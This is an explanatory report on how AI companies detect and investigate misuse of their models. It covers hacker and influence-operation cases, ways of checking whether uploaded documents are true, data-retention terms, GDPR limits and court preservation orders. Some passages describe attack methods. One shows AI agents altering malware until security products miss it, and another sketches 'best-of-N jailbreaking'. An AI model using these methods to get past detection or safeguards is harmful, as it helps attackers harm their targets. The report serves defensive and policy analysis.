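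Some victims might never have discovered on their own that their data had been stolen. Anthropic investigated several groups of criminals it suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. One group broke into a software company and, from there, took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The intruders may not have touched the customers' own computers, so their security staff may have had nothing to notice.

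Outsiders had found parts of the espionage campaign before Anthropic published its report. In July 2026, Microsoft described how the group reached targets through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic was able to explain how this method fitted into the rest of the group's work, including its particular interest in guests associated with Ukraine, such as officials and drone manufacturers.

If stolen records passed through the model, the provider may now hold private information about people who have never used its service and don't know it has their data.

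### How hackers work

After a break-in, a victim's security team usually has to reconstruct the attack from traces on its own machines. An AI company may be able to see the work that produced those traces. The suspected Russian spies, for example, had AI agents check whether security products could recognise their malware. If a product did, the agents altered the malware and tried again until it went undetected. A defender would have seen only new versions arriving, perhaps surprisingly fast. Knowing the reason helps defenders, because they can then expect blocking each known version to protect them for less time than it used to.

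One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Anthropic concludes from cases like this that people trying to identify attackers from public evidence can no longer treat an attack's sophistication as a reliable clue. Investigators used to see sophistication as a sign of a well-resourced group, often a state, but lone individuals can now run campaigns that would have required several skilled people a year earlier.

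Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable. To get a broader picture, it also studied 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI for tasks such as writing malware. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56%.

Anthropic can infer from the 67.3% figure that safeguards against malware development are relevant to most of the hackers it catches. The figure doesn't show that two thirds of all hackers use AI to write malware, because the sample excludes hackers who use other models or none, and those who used Claude without being caught. It may be too high even for Claude's hostile users, because a classifier will probably catch a larger share of the malware writers. Working malware is fairly distinctive, whereas a request to polish an email that will later carry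 it looks like office work.

The rise in risk is harder to interpret. Hackers may have started using Claude for more dangerous things, or their behaviour may have stayed the same while Anthropic became better at finding the serious cases. In the invented example below, a service has 1,000 riskier hostile accounts and 1,000 low-risk ones in both periods.

| Invented numbers | Hostile accounts in each period | Banned in the earlier period | Banned in the later period |
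|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or high risk | 1,000 | 200 | 500 |
| Low risk | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Medium or high risk, as a share of all | 50% | 33% | 56% |

If a company catches 20% of its riskier accounts at first and 50% later, while still catching 40% of the low-risk ones, that change alone is enough to reproduce Anthropic's figures. Better detection is less likely to be the full explanation, because several of the individual cases involve AI doing things in 2026 that earlier models could not have done. Still, a sample of banned accounts can't separate better detection from a real change in misuse. Anthropic could come closer to separating them by applying one fixed set of detection rules and risk ratings to both new logs and whatever old logs it still has.

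The number of banned accounts is also an unreliable measure of the number of people involved, since one hacker could open ten accounts and lose them all, or a whole team could share one. Nor is a ban evidence that the malware worked or harmed anyone.

### What outsiders could already see

Often the parts of an operation are public but the connection between them is hidden. In early 2025, OpenAI found a Chinese operation that produced short comments as well as long articles critical of the United States. Some of the comments appeared on X, and the articles ran in Spanish on Latin American news sites, sometimes as sponsored content. Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence team, said the company could not have connected the tweets with the articles without seeing how the operators used AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools*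 (2025).

Outsiders could have found out more on their own about the Iranian operation with seven invented journalists. One, Ervin B. Hoskins, claimed to be an American freelance writer. The Straits Times reported that Instagram's transparency information placed his account in Iran, and that X's showed he connected through a "West Asia android app". An editor who received a pitch from Hoskins could have checked both within minutes. The check would have raised doubts about him, but it would not have led the editor to the other six or to the ChatGPT accounts that were polishing all of their articles.

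Public evidence can also help identify people who don't appear in the provider's logs. From late 2025, a set of X accounts falsely claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. None of them appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI had to rely on their behaviour on X. They repeatedly interacted with accounts from "Tech and Tariffs", and accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. OpenAI concluded that the two sets were likely part of one network. OpenAI had an obvious interest in exposing a campaign against itself. Other researchers could in principle examine the same evidence, but this has become harder because X appears to have suspended the accounts that quoted the post.

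Investigators need both the operators' uploads and public evidence to judge an operation's effect. In the "Dark Clark" case, OpenAI used the operators' reports to identify campaigns, then searched for public evidence of each one. It found that campaigns that got false stories into established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI sees the same pattern across the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed.

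## Checking whether an uploaded document is true

An upload proves only that somebody gave the model a text. The claims in the text may still be false, as some in the "Dark Clark" memos were.

An uploaded document may exaggerate because its author was boasting to a boss or a customer. It may be fiction, since a novelist could ask a chatbot to make a secret policeman's report sound more bureaucratic. It may also be a forgery, planted by an adversary who knows that providers read uploads. Or it may be accurate but uploaded by someone innocent, such as a researcher or a reporter. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* describes a large leak from a communications platform used by Kremlin staff and the Social Design Agency, a Russian propaganda contractor under Western sanctions. The news outlet Delfi Estonia obtained the files and shared them with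 other journalists. If one of those journalists had pasted a file into a chatbot to translate it, the provider would have seen a genuine internal report on a Russian disinformation campaign in the account of someone trying to expose it.

An investigator has to work out whether an uploaded document is accurate and why the user has it, and can rarely do either from a single prompt. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone" of prompts that could be innocent or abusive.

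### The plan against Sanae Takaichi

OpenAI had an unusually good chance to compare uploads with events in the case of the user linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose status reports described "cyber special operations". In mid-October 2025, this user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China.

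According to OpenAI, the draft plan had six parts. Operators would post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi. They would attack her stance on immigration, partly by posing as foreign residents and emailing complaints to Japanese politicians. They would stir up pressure over the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, and direct anger at American tariffs to distract from Japan's relations with China. They would also spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

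ChatGPT refused to help, and the user stopped writing for a while. At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report on the campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish it. The report covered five of the six parts, all but Inner Mongolia, and mentioned that the operation had asked unnamed Japanese influencers for support. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* reported that the campaign had apparently gone ahead with other tools, likely Chinese models run locally.

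This sequence helps explain why the user had the document. A journalist with a leaked file would have little reason to request a plan and then, two weeks later, edit a report on how the plan went. A novelist might do both, though, so the sequence doesn't establish that a campaign took place.

The user also had ChatGPT edit regular reports on "cyber special operations" in general, which contained much bigger claims. The user wrote that 300 operators in one province were working on influence operations, that other provinces had equivalent teams, and that the operations ran on more than 300 foreign platforms. At various times the user mentioned over 100 tactics, from flooding conversations with irrelevant posts to hacking dissidents' livestreams. CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* pointed out that all of this came from a single account.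 OpenAI did not publish the evidence that tied the user to law enforcement, so outsiders can judge only how well the claims fit the public record.

### Comparing the claims with the public record

The best match is a hashtag, a Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". According to the status report, it was one of several the campaign had launched. OpenAI searched for it and found it in small quantities on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, starting in late October 2025. It appeared alongside memes that accused Takaichi of far-right connections and complained about the effect of American tariffs on Japanese farming.

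Those themes were weak evidence on their own, since any opponent of Takaichi might have called her far-right and many people complain about tariffs. The hashtag is better evidence because it was rare and slightly oddly worded. In November, accounts posting the same memes used a more idiomatic Japanese version of it. One YouTube channel put both versions under copies of the same video, which suggested to OpenAI that the operators had corrected their own phrase.

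The user probably didn't copy the hashtag from the web. The first posts came shortly before the status report, so copying was possible, but hardly anyone had seen them, and the user had described the campaign's themes to ChatGPT two weeks earlier.

The accounts' dates fit too. Many were created around late October, between the plan and the status report. One Pixiv account made all its posts on 27 October, the day somebody set up the YouTube channel. The platforms record these dates, so operators can't easily alter them. Still, new political accounts probably appear whenever a country gets a new prime minister, and the cluster of dates would be much weaker evidence if the accounts did not share a hashtag.

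One X account connected the campaign to other targets the user had named. On 19 November it posted five tweets with the hashtag. Its only earlier activity was nine replies in January 2025 to a tweet in which the dissident "Teacher Li" quoted a study by the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The replies insulted both Li and the group. A Japanese voter who disliked Takaichi would be unlikely to have posted them.

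Older claims were easier to match to real events, but most of the matches are weaker evidence. The user described how operators had falsely announced the death of the dissident Jie Lijian by mass-posting an obituary and photos of a gravestone. OpenAI found an X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that had tweeted an obituary on 24 August 2023. That October, Voice of America's Chinese service reported that such rumours had spread in August. Lyngaas cites this in *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* as an example of investigators matching the user's descriptions to real activity. The hoax did happen, but an officer who had no part in it could have read about it and taken the credit two years later. OpenAI also wrote that it could not attribute the X account to any specific operation.

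The user also claimed that colleagues had built a website exposing personal information about more than 20 dissidents, which the user called, in Chinese, a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same phrase is the logo of "revealscum", a site that OpenAI exposed in May 2024 and linked to Spamouflage, a Chinese influence operation. In 2023, Meta had attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. Anyone could have read the logo, so the match shows that the user knew of the site, not that the user's colleagues built it.

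Two other matches would have been harder to copy from a news story. The user claimed that operators had created fake Bluesky accounts in the names of leading dissidents before the dissidents could join. OpenAI found five accounts there that appeared to impersonate Hui Bo, one of the targets the user named, all created on 5 December 2024. The shared date suggests that a single operator created them, but doesn't show who it was. The user also described a smear that tied three dissidents to one sex scandal. OpenAI found posts on several platforms, apparently going back to mid-2023, that always named the same three people together.

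### What OpenAI could not check

OpenAI could not connect many of the other tactics to any visible activity. In some cases only a social network would have the evidence. The user claimed, for example, that operators had sent terrorist images by private message to a pro-Taiwan account on X. The user also claimed that they had provoked Hui Bo into arguments and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could see that X had restricted Hui's account, but not the reason.

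Other claims were about offline events. The user wrote that operators had posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently in the United States, that their public statements were illegal. In China, plain-clothes officers had supposedly put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed the posters, and circulated the pictures as if the posters were authentic.

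OpenAI also could not count the staff. It wrote only that the operations seemed to involve "at least hundreds" of people, and did not multiply 300 operators by the number of Chinese provinces to publish an alarming total. Even the cautious figure comes from the user's own reports.

Some of the user's claims are more believable because they are unflattering. The user reported in one update that platforms had taken down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. In another, the user reported that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts (less than 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. Someone inventing a success to impress their boss would probably have reported better results, although a unit that wants more staff also has reason to report difficulties.

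The public evidence also points to a small audience. By 28 November, none of the YouTube channel's versions of the anti-Takaichi video had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. OpenAI's search was probably incomplete because some accounts had been removed. Harassment can do harm without reaching a wide audience, however. The user reported that some dissidents had become less active or given up, and OpenAI warned against taking those claims lightly, though it had not confirmed them.

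### How much a match is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after seeing new evidence, helps to explain why the hashtag is worth more than the obituary. For an uploaded report, it works like this:

odds after the match = odds before the match × (chance of a match if the report is true ÷ chance of a match if it is invented)

Suppose an investigator starts with even odds that a report is true. If it is true, a search has only a 60% chance of finding the hashtag the report mentions, because platforms may already have deleted the posts. If the report is invented, the chance is 1%. A match is therefore 60 times as likely if the report is true, which moves the odds to 60 to 1, or a probability of 98%. But if the writer could have copied the hashtag from public posts, an invented report might have a 30% chance of producing a match. A match then only doubles the odds,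 and the probability rises to 67%.

The table adds a more sceptical starting point and shows what happens when the search finds nothing.

| Invented numbers | Match found, starting from 50% | Match found, starting from 10% | Nothing found, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail that is hard to copy (60% if true, 1% if invented) | 98% | 87% | 29% |
| Detail the writer could have copied (60% if true, 30% if invented) | 67% | 18% | 36% |

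A true report is equally likely to produce a match in both rows. The difference comes entirely from how easily an invented report could match, which is easy to forget after a successful search. A failed search is evidence against the report but doesn't disprove it.

Several matches can add up, but only if they are independent. Two copyable details from unrelated sources would raise the probability from 50% to 80%. If both appeared in the same news article, anyone who had read it would know both, so the second would add almost nothing.

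The number of searches also matters. If an investigator looked for traces of 100 invented claims, and each had a 1% chance of matching something by accident, there would be a 63% chance of at least one match. This user mentions over 100 tactics, so it's important to know how many claims the investigators tried to confirm. OpenAI describes its successful searches in detail and acknowledges that it found no match for many tactics, but it gives no count.

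A match also supports some claims much more than others. The hashtag is good evidence that the user had inside knowledge of the campaign against Takaichi, and it makes the user more credible in general. However, a handful of people could have posted everything OpenAI found, so the hashtag is barely evidence that there were 300 operators.

### Exaggerated and planted documents

The leaked files from the Social Design Agency show that a contractor can report figures that outsiders cannot check. One internal report covers a fake news video claiming that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought his mother a $3.2 million apartment in Dubai. The report estimated that the material could have reached 86 million views, a figure that RFE/RL describes as impossible to verify independently. It credited 19 "project contractors" who shared the story abroad with just over 10 million views.

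The file's metadata dates it to 9 June 2025, five days after the video went online. That fits an agency writing up its own work, but it also fits one taking credit for somebody else's success. The plan against Takaichi is stronger evidence because the user uploaded it before the known posts appeared.

In *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, Pamment and Tsurtsumia studied more than 3,000 leaked documents about the agency. They concluded that some Western analysts had overestimated the impact of its Doppelgänger campaign, which used fake copies of news websites. They also found that the agency had exploited countermeasures to strengthen its own position. A provider that publishes an adversary's inflated figures without a warning could likewise give the adversary something to show its funders.

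Proposals and drafts need similar care. One user connected to the Russian propaganda network Rybar asked ChatGPT for help with plans for interference in Africa. The most ambitious plan had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI looked for activity on the ground matching any of the plans and found none. GBH reported that in a Chinese case from 2025, users had ChatGPT analyse a letter to an American senator about a nomination, and OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent it.

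A planted document is harder to catch because the person who plants it can also fake the evidence that supports it. A rival agency could upload a fake status report and then post its hashtag from ten new accounts. No outsider could have copied the hashtag in advance, but the match would still be worthless as evidence because the forger created both the report and the posts.

Investigators can guard against forgeries by giving more weight to evidence that is old, hard to produce or outside a forger's control. The Bluesky accounts and the January replies to Teacher Li existed many months before the user asked for the Takaichi plan, so a forger would have needed a lot of patience or good knowledge of existing accounts. A long account history full of dull office work is also hard to fake, and the provider is best placed to judge it because outsiders can't see it.

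Denials are usually less helpful. Savov reports in *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations* that Mao Ning, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokeswoman, said she saw no basis for OpenAI's accusation. The ministry would presumably have said much the same either way, so its denial hardly changes the odds that the accusation is true.

### Attribution and confidence

Even when a document is accurate, its author may be hard to identify. Attribution, the judgement about who is behind an activity, can stop at a country, an institution or a named person. In *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), OpenAI judged only that the accounts likely came from China and were likely supporting activities "aligned with the interests of the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. An unpaid enthusiast could fit that description, so it does not establish that the party gave the orders.

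"Consistent with" is another phrase that commits an investigator to very little. OpenAI's *Phishing and Scripting Support* (2025) describes hackers who showed "hallmarks consistent with" work for Chinese intelligence, including their use of Chinese and their interest in Taiwan's semiconductor industry. A commercial spy might share both traits. The activity also overlapped with that of hacking groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking. The registration address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages is much better evidence of a link to known attacks, because few innocent people would use such an address.

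OpenAI uses "likely" for the origin of some accounts and "very likely" for others, without giving percentages. Readers may interpret these words differently. American intelligence agencies have a published scale on which "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%, and an AI company could easily adopt a similar scale.

A confident accusation also needs evidence that others can examine, especially when the accuser has a commercial interest. In September 2026, OpenAI said that people associated with the Chinese company Moonshot AI were behind parts of a distillation attack, in which somebody collects a model's outputs to train another model. According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI offered no hard evidence. Moonshot is a competitor, and outsiders can't check the accusation, though OpenAI may have good evidence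 that it can't publish without revealing how it catches such attacks.

Retellings of a case often drop the careful wording of the original. OpenAI's full report on the "cyber special operations" repeatedly qualifies its claims with phrases such as "according to the user". OpenAI's newsletter, *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, more confidently promised details of a "maturing bureaucratized system" inside China. Taiwan News stated as fact that operators had posed as American immigration officials. A statement in Teacher Li's name, *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, treats the 300 operators in one province as documented. Li is a good witness to the harassment he received, but he had no way to count the people sending it.

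Every mention of the figure of 300 leads back to one ChatGPT account, but an investigator who later found it in several places might think that several sources had confirmed it. OpenAI's *Data Center Bandwagon* reports that another Chinese team requested insults about Li, which is independent evidence that Li is a target, but not of the number of operators.

### A procedure for checking an upload

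1. Separate each claim from the evidence for it. The logs establish that a user asked ChatGPT to edit a report; they don't establish that 300 people work in the user's province. Investigators should list every claim they try to check, including those for which they find nothing, so that a few lucky matches don't look like a pattern.

2. Ask who the document was written for. Staff and sellers both have reasons to exaggerate, so figures that would disappoint the intended reader deserve more trust. If there is no obvious reader, the text may be fiction or somebody's research.

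3. Look for details the writer could not have copied. Before searching, investigators should write down what they would expect to find if the claim were true, and afterwards check when each trace became public. They should also consider whether the user could have created the trace.

4. State confidence separately for each conclusion. In the Takaichi case, a reasonable summary would be that the user very likely had inside knowledge of the campaign, that the campaign probably reached few people, and that the number of operators is unverified. Confidence about who the user works for needs its own sentence.

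5. Have someone argue the innocent reading. A colleague who hasn't worked on the case should get the same file and make the best argument that the user is a novelist, a researcher or a journalist, or that somebody planted the document. In the Takaichi case, the colleague would have trouble explaining how a novelist came to know a hashtag that almost nobody had seen. If the innocent reading survives, the investigators should lower their stated confidence or find a test that would separate the two readings, such as checking whether the same account has also been editing chapters of a novel.

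## What users have been promised about their conversations

To check an upload as thoroughly as OpenAI checked the plan against Takaichi, investigators have to read weeks of one person's conversations and keep the important ones. AI companies disclose in their terms that they may do this, but the terms differ between products and are much clearer about how long a company keeps text than about who reads it.

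### The written terms

The table compares four sets of terms. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) covers ChatGPT, and its developer documentation covers the API. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers Claude's consumer plans. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies to businesses that previously had Anthropic store nothing and now want its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos.

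| Product | Date of terms | Ordinary chats | Chats that break the rules, or seem to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT consumer plans, Europe | 24 August 2026 | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | No fixed limit once OpenAI bans the account or content |
| Claude consumer plans | Undated | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |
| OpenAI API | Undated | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | Longer if "reasonably necessary" to protect OpenAI's services or other people |
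| Claude Fable and Mythos, business use | In force since 9 June 2026 | 30 days | Longer if automated systems flag them |

*Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, by Microsoft employee Singh (2025), described a similar 30-day limit for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where OpenAI cannot see the text. In 2025, Google's privacy notice for the Gemini app warned users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a human reviewer to see. Google could keep reviewed chats for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even if the user deleted the originals.

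Investigators depend on the longer retention periods. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts covered a year of activity, which would have been difficult if the company had deleted everything after 30 days. But Anthropic can keep a consumer's chat for two years because an automated system flagged it, before anyone has confirmed that the user broke a rule. OpenAI's European policy ties longer storage to a ban. In the hypothetical service with 100 million accounts, a rule like Anthropic's would let the company keep text from about 100,000 innocent people for two years. The company could avoid most of this by deleting the text as soon as a second check clears it. Anthropic can also keep chats for longer than two years, since it reserves the right "in all cases" to keep them as necessary to combat violations.

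OpenAI's European policy says that the company monitors content to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse. It doesn't say whether people or software do the monitoring, though it links to a longer explanation, and it lists "safety services" among the outside contractors that may handle personal data. Anthropic's terms for Fable and Mythos are more specific about who may read chats. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag. A log that the reviewers can't alter records every access. Anthropic makes these commitments to businesses, so someone with a personal subscription can't assume that they apply.

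OpenAI and Anthropic let users stop their chats from training future models, but no setting lets users opt out of safety monitoring. OpenAI deletes ChatGPT's Temporary Chats within 30 days unless it needs them for safety or legal reasons. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* let the company train its safety models on flagged chats from users who had never agreed to training. ConductAtlas, which tracks such policies, describes a later version with a similar exception for users who have opted out.

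### What zero retention covers

Agreements to store nothing, known as zero data retention, are open only to some business customers. OpenAI must approve each customer, which is then responsible for making sure its own users follow the rules. The agreements have exceptions, such as when a classifier detects a possible image of child sexual abuse and OpenAI keeps the image for a person to check.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models when reasonably necessary "to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". It may then keep the content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it. It has to notify the customer in writing first, which is fair to honest businesses but would also warn a customer who is hostile. The notice is less likely to warn the suspect if the suspect is one of the customer's users, because it goes to the customer.

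Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models in June 2026, partly to catch attacks such as "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, told Anthropic they found it difficult to use models on these terms. The company announced a compromise on 1 September, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Until storage under the customer's control is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications, as Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains, though classifiers still check their traffic as it arrives.

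OpenAI has never offered zero retention on consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. A bank can therefore get a stronger promise about its spreadsheets than a consumer can get about medical details shared with ChatGPT.

### Whether accepting the terms is enough

The case for reading flagged chats starts with consent. Companies say in their policies that they monitor for misuse, and users accept those policies when they sign up. An investigator who opens a flagged chat is doing what the company said it would do. Honest users also benefit, since they are among fraudsters' targets.

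That argument may satisfy contract law, but few people read the terms. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a summer 2024 survey of 906 British adults who used chatbots at least once a week. Most did not know that companies could train models on their chats, or that users could opt out. The questions covered training, not safety review, and people may have learned more since. Still, training is the better-known use of chats, so people who don't know about it probably don't know about safety review either.

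The chats can also be very personal. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), compared talking to an AI with talking to a doctor or a lawyer, and wrote that an AI account may be among the most sensitive a person ever has. It's unclear how many users confide that much, because most of the British respondents said they didn't share sensitive data. But the chats a classifier is most likely to flag may well be the most private ones, such as those about drug use, violence at home or a crime in the user's past.

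Doctors and lawyers sometimes break a confidence too, for instance when a patient seriously threatens to kill someone. The law and their professional bodies decide when they may do so, whereas AI companies largely write their own exceptions. OpenAI's European policy, for example, lets the company share personal data with governments and "industry peers" if it determines, "in our sole discretion", that someone has violated its terms.

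With wording that broad, safety work could turn into general intelligence gathering without breaching the policy. A classifier might reasonably flag the leaked Kremlin file that the reporter is translating, and a reviewer might reasonably open it. Once the reviewer understands who the user is, the safety question is settled, but the file would still interest anyone who studies Russian propaganda. If the reviewer then copies it, the company is taking intelligence from a customer who did nothing wrong. The same would be true if staff searched everyone's chats for the name of a foreign ministry because a government was curious about it.

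A company can guard against this by limiting the purpose of an investigation. Staff would open an account only if they suspected a specific violation, write down the suspicion first, and copy only material that bears on it. Someone outside the investigations team would compare the written suspicions with the access log, since even a tamper-proof log doesn't help much if nobody reads it. Under these rules the company would go without the reporter's file, which seems acceptable, especially as the reporter may well publish the contents.

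Companies could also tell users about human review where they type, instead of in a policy. They would probably lose little intelligence at first, because adversaries were still pasting in internal reports in October 2026, after more than two years of published cases. The greater harm might be to people with an embarrassing or frightening problem, who could decide not to ask for help at all. The company would therefore have to state in the notice how rarely staff read chats and why, and make sure this was true.

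### The European test

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data, so companies don't always need it. In its European policy, OpenAI cites another ground, "legitimate interests", for work against misuse wherever no specific law obliges it to act. A company that uses this ground must have a legitimate purpose, need the data for that purpose, and make sure the interests of the people whose data it uses don't outweigh its own.

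Suppose a ChatGPT user in Belgium uploads a spreadsheet of 40 exiled activists, with their home addresses and notes on whom they meet, and asks for a weekly summary of their movements. A classifier flags this as possible surveillance, and an investigator wants to review the account.

Stopping people from using the service to track dissidents is a legitimate interest under the GDPR, whose preamble gives fraud prevention as an example. Collecting evidence for the police is different. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a private company cannot, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in sharing information with law enforcement to prevent or prosecute crimes, because that aim is unrelated to its business. A company may still share data when the law requires it to. The investigator in this example should therefore be able to justify each step as protecting the service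 and the people its users might harm.

**Necessity** means the investigator should use the least intrusive method that works. Software could first search the rest of the account for relevant exchanges, and the investigator could view the spreadsheet with names masked. Reading a year of the user's chats about their health would fail this part of the test.

**Balance.** This part depends on what the user could reasonably expect and how much harm the reading might do. The investigator doesn't yet know whether the user is a spy. The user may instead work for a human rights group that keeps the list to warn the activists. The first look has to be fair to that person too, so it should be brief, and the company should delete its copy if the innocent explanation holds up. If the account also contains a report addressed to a foreign security ministry, a much longer look is justified.

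A brief first look would probably pass all three parts. But the spreadsheet also reveals political opinions and perhaps ethnic origin, which get extra protection under the GDPR. In addition to a legitimate interest, the company would need one of a short list of exceptions, such as a substantial public interest set out in law, and none of them clearly covers an investigator at an AI company. A general sentence in a privacy policy does not fix this problem, which looks like the weakest point in the legal case for such work in Europe.

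Europeans also have a right to object when a company processes their data on the basis of legitimate interests. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. It could probably show such grounds if the person objecting ran a surveillance operation, but a human rights worker who wanted a wrongly flagged chat deleted would have a much better chance of succeeding.

### People named in the uploads

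The 40 activists never accepted the providers' terms, and neither did the men whom "Date Bait" defrauded or the people whose identity records were among the 300,000 stolen in North Africa. Users' consent therefore can't justify reading or storing information about these people.

Most people listed in an uploaded file would presumably want somebody to notice that a stranger had their details, and would be worse off if the provider ignored the file to protect the stranger's privacy. But they have no reason to want a second copy of their data at an American company. The retention rules serve them badly. A user can delete an ordinary chat, but after a ban the provider may keep the file for years, and the people listed in it can't delete it.

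The GDPR normally requires a company to tell people when it has obtained their data from someone else. It makes exceptions, for example when telling them would take disproportionate effort or seriously undermine the purpose of the processing. A provider could often rely on these exceptions during an investigation, but that would be harder a year after closing the uploader's account.

The activists would have these rights even if they lived outside Europe, because OpenAI's Irish company is responsible for the data of users in Belgium, and the GDPR's protection doesn't depend on nationality or residence. European law probably doesn't cover the "Date Bait" records, since neither the scammers nor their targets seem to have been in Europe. A victim's legal protection can therefore depend on where the offender opened an account.

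Providers can do better than the legal minimum by keeping less data. To show that hackers stole 300,000 identity records, an investigator needs only the source of the records, the number stolen and about ten examples. If the provider may have to recognise the same data later, it can store a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code calculated from its contents, and delete the file. If the data identifies dissidents, the provider may have to keep their names and contact details until it has decided whether to warn them, but it can store those separately from the rest of the case and restrict access more tightly.

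### When a court overrides a promise to delete

A lawsuit can also prevent a company from keeping its promise to delete conversations. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT's output logs as possible evidence. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explained that the order applied even to chats that users had deleted. It covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without zero retention, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu.

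OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. In October, the company wrote that it was still storing a limited set of chats from April to September because the publishers continued to demand it. It no longer had to keep chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or Britain. According to OpenAI, only a small legal and security team could open the stored chats, and only to meet legal obligations. If the company followed that rule, its threat investigators gained nothing from the order, even though OpenAI was keeping far more than usual.

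In a separate dispute over what the publishers could see, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on 7 November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed, and declined to reconsider in early December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). She reasoned that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, given the removal of identifying details and a court order protecting the data. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the district court upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. District Judge Sidney Stein found that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). Removing names helps, but a chat that mentions someone's town,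 job and illness may still identify them.

The publishers have since complained that OpenAI kept too little. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reported their request for sanctions on 9 July, and Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported that they accused the company of deleting ChatGPT logs. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported that the copyright claims were still undecided in early November, when the publishers were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without a full trial.

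The preservation order didn't affect zero-retention customers because there was nothing to preserve. By the same logic, a provider's files on banned accounts, including any information about victims, are subject to court orders for as long as they exist. Providers should treat that as a drawback of a long retention period.

### Technical limits and their cost in intelligence

A provider can also build its systems so that its own staff can't read certain conversations. A model normally needs readable text to answer a question, so the provider can't simply keep the text encrypted throughout, but it can control what happens to the text afterwards and who holds the encryption keys.

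OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced one such design, Private Safety Processing, in August. Software looks for patterns across related requests while the text stays in storage that the customer controls. If the software finds a problem, the customer gets a full alert, but OpenAI receives only the category and severity. OpenAI can act against the account without seeing the content. The customer can choose to share more, for example to appeal.

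"Zero retention" in this case means that OpenAI holds no copy of its own, though other copies can exist. According to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective, the system writes encrypted copies of flagged interactions, and of a sample of others, to the customer's storage. The copies expire after 30 days, and OpenAI keeps an index of where they are.

In August, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said Anthropic and OpenAI differed over who holds the evidence, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert. Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's position. Under its new safeguards for large customers, flags go directly to the customer, and Anthropic's staff don't have to review anything.

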